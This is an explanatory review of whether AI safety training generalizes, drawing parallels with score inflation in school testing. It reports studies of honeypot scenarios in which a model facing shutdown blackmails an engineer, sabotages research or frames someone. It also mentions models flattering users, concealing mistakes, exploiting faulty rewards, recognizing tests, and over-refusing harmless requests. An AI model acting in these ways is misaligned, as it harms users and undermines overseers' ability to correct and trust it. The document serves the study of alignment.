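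Together, the topic figures imply that Staged-Competence gave harmful responses to about 5.6% of requests, which is lower than its average on any of the three test sets in the main results. The topic figures probably come from different training runs, so comparing them with the main results requires some caution.

Progress was also uneven between topics. The rate of harmful responses fell from 36% to 5% for fraud and from 24% to 4% for malware, but only from 42% to 19% for unqualified professional advice and from 52% to 32% for requests that the judge could not clearly classify as harmful. The model seems to have learned most where a request is plainly harmful and less where the right answer depends on context. Some of the difference could come from the judge, because ambiguous requests are harder to assess.

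The three sets differ in wording and topic, but all mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, the same behaviour that the preference pairs rewarded. The results support the claim that Staged-Competence makes refusal apply more widely. They do not show any effect on truthfulness, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to refusal strictness. A model that has learned to refuse requests about fraud could still flatter a user or conceal its own mistakes, and Kumar and colleagues did not test for either.

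## Teaching Claude Why: whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Education researchers check whether higher scores reflect more learning by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that their teachers have not prepared them for. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* defines scores as inflated if the gains do not carry over to other tests. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar check on safety training.

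### A second test of the same subject

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) compared tests in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) called the study one of the first of its kind. Until 1986 the district gave third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C in the study). It then switched to a similar one (Test B). The district published each school's results, and schools felt pressure to raise them.

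The tests report scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a third-grader in spring, and each 0.1 represents a month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C and 3.7 in the first year of Test B. By 1990 its score on Test B had risen to 4.3, so the pupils seemed to have improved by six months.

In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Test C's scores were based on an older, easier national comparison. On a newer one, the median was 3.7, the same as on Test B when that test was new. None of the improvement on Test B showed up on Test C.

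The researchers also compared individual pupils' scores on the district's own Test B with their scores on a second test. One group took a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions. Another took a test the researchers had written to cover the same content, with open-ended questions and questions that had more than one right answer. Such questions are harder in themselves, so the researchers used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on the same scale. The table shows how much lower each group scored on its second test than on Test B.

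| Second test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 1 month, 0 percentile points | 1 month, 2 percentile points |
| Test C | 7 months, 16 percentile points | 0 months, 4 percentile points |
| Same content, different format | 7 months, 15 percentile points | 3 months, 7 percentile points |

The results for the parallel form suggest that pupils tried about as hard on the researchers' tests as on the official one, and that teachers had not simply drilled them on particular questions. The pupils' learning helped them on any version of Test B but much less on other tests. For a language model, fresh prompts from the same source as the training prompts are like a parallel form. Testing on them can reveal memorized items but would not detect this kind of score inflation.

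The evidence is weaker in reading, where the median school's Test B score rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990, so there was little gain to inflate. The two commercial tests may also have covered slightly different topics. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the district and the tests are unidentified. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because the study was politically risky, and another district withdrew weeks before testing. The study cannot prove that pressure caused the gap, because it had no similar district for comparison where little depended on Test B. But the gap in mathematics is large and appears on two quite different tests.

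### Honeypots, advice and stories

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. The researchers measured how often models chose the unethical option in three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

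The experiments in "Teaching Claude Why" mostly gave further training to Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. These models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have described the scenarios.

The researchers first tried training the model on cases like the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not misbehaved. Supervised training on these lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled new responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect human oversight, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the model more often explained its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave, and training on them reduced misbehaviour much more.

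In another dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number and instead discusses the risks and who should decide. The model uses no tools in these conversations and has no goal of its own to protect.

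| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, bait not taken | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

These honeypots are the equivalent of Test B. Kutasov and colleagues also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on that assessment, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. The two approaches would have seemed equally good from the honeypot results alone.

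Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. This is weaker evidence than the experiments provide, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents written by other models. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. After brief ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed in 19% of tests, compared with 65% without the documents. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table,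 because the experiment began with a less fully trained model and counted only blackmail.

The benefit of the documents also survived reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several versions of a Haiku-class model on tasks that reward harmlessness, and the versions that had first been trained on the documents stayed ahead of the others. Trainers usually apply difficulty matching during reinforcement learning, and this result suggests that a good starting point can last through that stage.

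### Content rather than difficulty

Kutasov and colleagues varied the content of the training data, but they did not sort prompts by pass rate or compare easy ones with hard ones. They came closest to varying difficulty when they trained on well-behaved responses that followed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve a goal. The instruction makes good behaviour harder. They report in an appendix that adding it lowered the misbehaviour rate further, but they give no figure.

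Their results still show that nearly the same prompts could provide almost all of the benefit or very little of it, depending on the responses. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left this step out, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of honeypots, down from 22% before training. When they instead left out the step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate.

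Difficulty matching selects only the prompts, and in reinforcement learning the model generates the responses. If the reward does not distinguish a thoughtful refusal from a lucky one, choosing better prompts cannot make training favour the thoughtful one.

In another experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied background instructions to simple chat exercises, without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot results improved somewhat faster. A pass rate cannot show the value of such variety, because fifty prompts with a 50% pass rate may be fifty different situations or fifty versions of the same one.

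Most of the comparisons used supervised training, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their audits cover a finite set of failures and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

### From one level of difficulty to another

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did vary difficulty, but tested skills rather than values. They collected existing results on six sets of questions in science, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Between 4,354 and 5,870 language models had answered each set, far more than the number of people most human testing programmes use to calibrate a question. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to the answers and divided each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

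They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, some models did worse than before training. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones.

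The Qwen models improved at several levels of difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the Llama models hardly improved. Training on ARC, a set of science questions, had almost no effect anywhere. The groups of questions were small, ranging from about 76 to 1,200, so some models had little to learn from.

The training method may explain why these results differ from those of Pikus and colleagues, who found that the hardest tenth of examples gives the largest gains. They used GRPO, in which a model learns from its own successes, while Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate given answers. Imitating the answer to a question far beyond a model's ability may teach it little that it can use elsewhere.

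For a trainer who matches prompt difficulty to the model's ability, the lesson depends on how narrow the band of accepted pass rates is and whether it moves as the model improves. Suppose prompt difficulties are normally distributed around the model's ability, with a standard deviation of 2 units. A filter that accepts pass rates between 25% and 75% then keeps 42% of the prompts, while one that accepts 40% to 60% keeps 16%. If the model's ability rises by 2 units during training, the wider band moves with it and accepts 65% of the prompts at some point in the run.

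Matched training therefore usually covers a wider range of difficulty than the training Kordi and colleagues studied, unless the trainer chooses a fixed band in advance or the model barely improves. They did not test mixtures of difficulty or adaptive selection, but their results give a reason to keep testing a model on items that the filter has dropped as too easy. In safety training, these would include blunt requests for something plainly harmful. If refusals followed the same pattern as performance on the BBH questions, training only on borderline requests could weaken refusals of blunt ones, though there is no direct evidence that this happens.

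### Whether matched prompts teach a general rule

Matching prompts to a model's ability may improve its values, because a model can pass easy prompts with a crude rule, such as refusing anything that mentions a weapon, and success doesn't push it to learn a better one. When the crude rule works only half the time, training should favour whatever separates the successes from the failures. If that is an understanding of harm, it should also help in situations the prompts didn't cover.

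The best support for this comes from Staged-Competence. It greatly reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar requests, even though Kumar and colleagues found that all five training methods scored within about three points of one another at ordering held-out pairs from the original source. The training schedule can evidently affect how far refusals carry over to new requests, but Staged-Competence does not match its pairs to the model's current ability.

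Results in mathematics are mixed. SEELE's matched hints beat random ones on out-of-domain tests, but LILO's choice of prompts did not improve how well learning carried over to test questions.

The argument also has a flaw. As the Maths Garden strategies suggested, a model that strictly followed a crude rule would always fail the prompts that best expose the rule, so a filter would remove them. Matching therefore helps only if the model applies the rule inconsistently.

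The opposing argument is that matching concentrates training on whatever the scorer rewards in prompts the model only sometimes gets right. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in half of its rollouts, and 80% of these refusals are reactions to an alarming word while 20% come from recognizing the harm. Every refusal earns a reward of 1, so GRPO gives them all the same advantage. If training raises the probability of every refusal by the same factor until the model always refuses, 80% of its refusals will still be reactions to the alarming word.

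The method also limits which strategies a model can learn. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model consistently produces for a given prompt. The paper contrasts GRPO with a method that can reinforce a rare strategy if it scores well, because it takes one response to each of 160 prompts and trains on the ten best and ten worst. A 50% pass rate ensures that GRPO has successes to reinforce, but those successes may all rely on the same shallow strategy.

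In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training that improved mainly what was easy to score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, using a single reward for a safe response. On a benchmark that checks answers and reasoning separately, safe answers rose from 72% to 99%, but the score for the reasoning behind them rose only from 25% to 27%. The reasoning score reached 78% with separate rewards that included one for safety reasoning. PPO, an older algorithm, reached 46% with the single reward, so the choice of algorithm also mattered.

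Schools respond to incentives in a similar way. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology), Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, writes that teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking when tests covered only simple skills.

However, this problem comes from the reward, so random prompts would not solve it. With the same reward, matching probably speeds up training in whatever direction the reward points, because fewer groups of rollouts all get the same score. That would increase the benefit of a good reward and the harm of a bad one. Matching can also change the direction of training by changing the mix of prompts, as when a filter drops the harmful requests that a model reliably refuses. Neither argument shows that a 50% pass rate has any special effect on values.

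### How far narrow training can spread

Training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere, sometimes for the worse. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for risky advice on a single task. Without a countermeasure, misaligned behaviour rose almost to its maximum, both on that task and on unrelated questions. In other runs, the researchers gave the model different collections of documents before reinforcement learning. One collection about unsafe behaviour kept misalignment close to zero on both measures in every run, as long as the test left out the instruction that the documents had linked to such behaviour. Collections on unrelated subjects, such as baking, often failed to stop misalignment from spreading to unrelated questions.

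The effects of training on bad advice spread more widely than those of training on Claude's good conduct in honeypots. One possible reason is that refusing to blackmail someone is ordinary behaviour for an assistant, so it reveals little about the assistant's character, while repeatedly giving dangerous advice suggests a very different one. Another is that a model that already behaves well in most situations has more room to get worse than to get better. Both explanations are speculative, but the contrast suggests that the content of the training matters more than how many kinds of situation it includes.

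Training aimed at safety benchmarks can also carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents used several public benchmarks for each failure and tried to preserve the model's general abilities. Their best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark and in audits lasting several turns. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

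This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of scenario did little to improve results on a broad audit. An agent that has to improve several benchmarks at once has less opportunity to exploit the peculiarities of any one. The held-out tests also measured the failure the agent was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's assessment covered many others. Less deception on a new benchmark is encouraging, but it does not show that the model has become less willing to sabotage research.

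Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is more pessimistic overall. *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarises experience and does not report an experiment, but the team investigates such failures in Anthropic's own models. Its judgement is consistent with the success of the advice and story datasets, since training that often fails to carry over can still sometimes succeed.

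Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That could make poor generalization harder to detect, because auditors who read only a model's words may miss the reasons for its behaviour. For example, a model might do well on an unfamiliar test because it has recognized that it is being tested.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained some models on difficulty-matched prompts and others on random ones, then compared their values in unfamiliar situations. In the closest experiment, part of the work on SAVeR², Sun and colleagues scored each prompt's difficulty from the average reward of several responses. They discarded the easy prompts and sampled the rest so that most were close to a target difficulty, which they set according to the model's size. The training reward rose and levelled off with this selection,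 but never settled with random prompts.

That is evidence that matching can stabilize safety training, but it is little evidence about values. The rewards in the two runs came from different prompts, and the main table of held-out results, which compares versions of the method with one part removed, does not include random selection. The full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44 to 93, but it also included new rewards, a supervised warm-up and a way of protecting reasoning ability. Some of the gain reflects strictness. After training, this model refused 48% of harmless requests on three over-refusal tests, up from 5%. A separate version that was also trained on harmless prompts refused 22%, but scored about 3 points lower on two safety benchmarks.

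A direct test would train three identical copies of a model with the same reward and the same number of rollouts, counting those the filter discards. The first copy would train on matched prompts and the second on random ones. The third would train on random prompts with the same mix of topics as the matched set, because a filter can change the topics as well as the difficulty. The researchers would then test all three on new prompts from the same source, on other benchmarks, and in situations as different from the training as the honeypots are from requests for advice.

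If one copy misbehaved in 15% of situations and another in 10%, testing each in 1,000 independent situations would give the difference a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish those two copies, but repeated training runs can differ by several points, so the researchers would need to train each version several times. If the matched copies did better than the random ones but no better than those with the same mix of topics, the improvement would likely be due to the topics rather than the difficulty.
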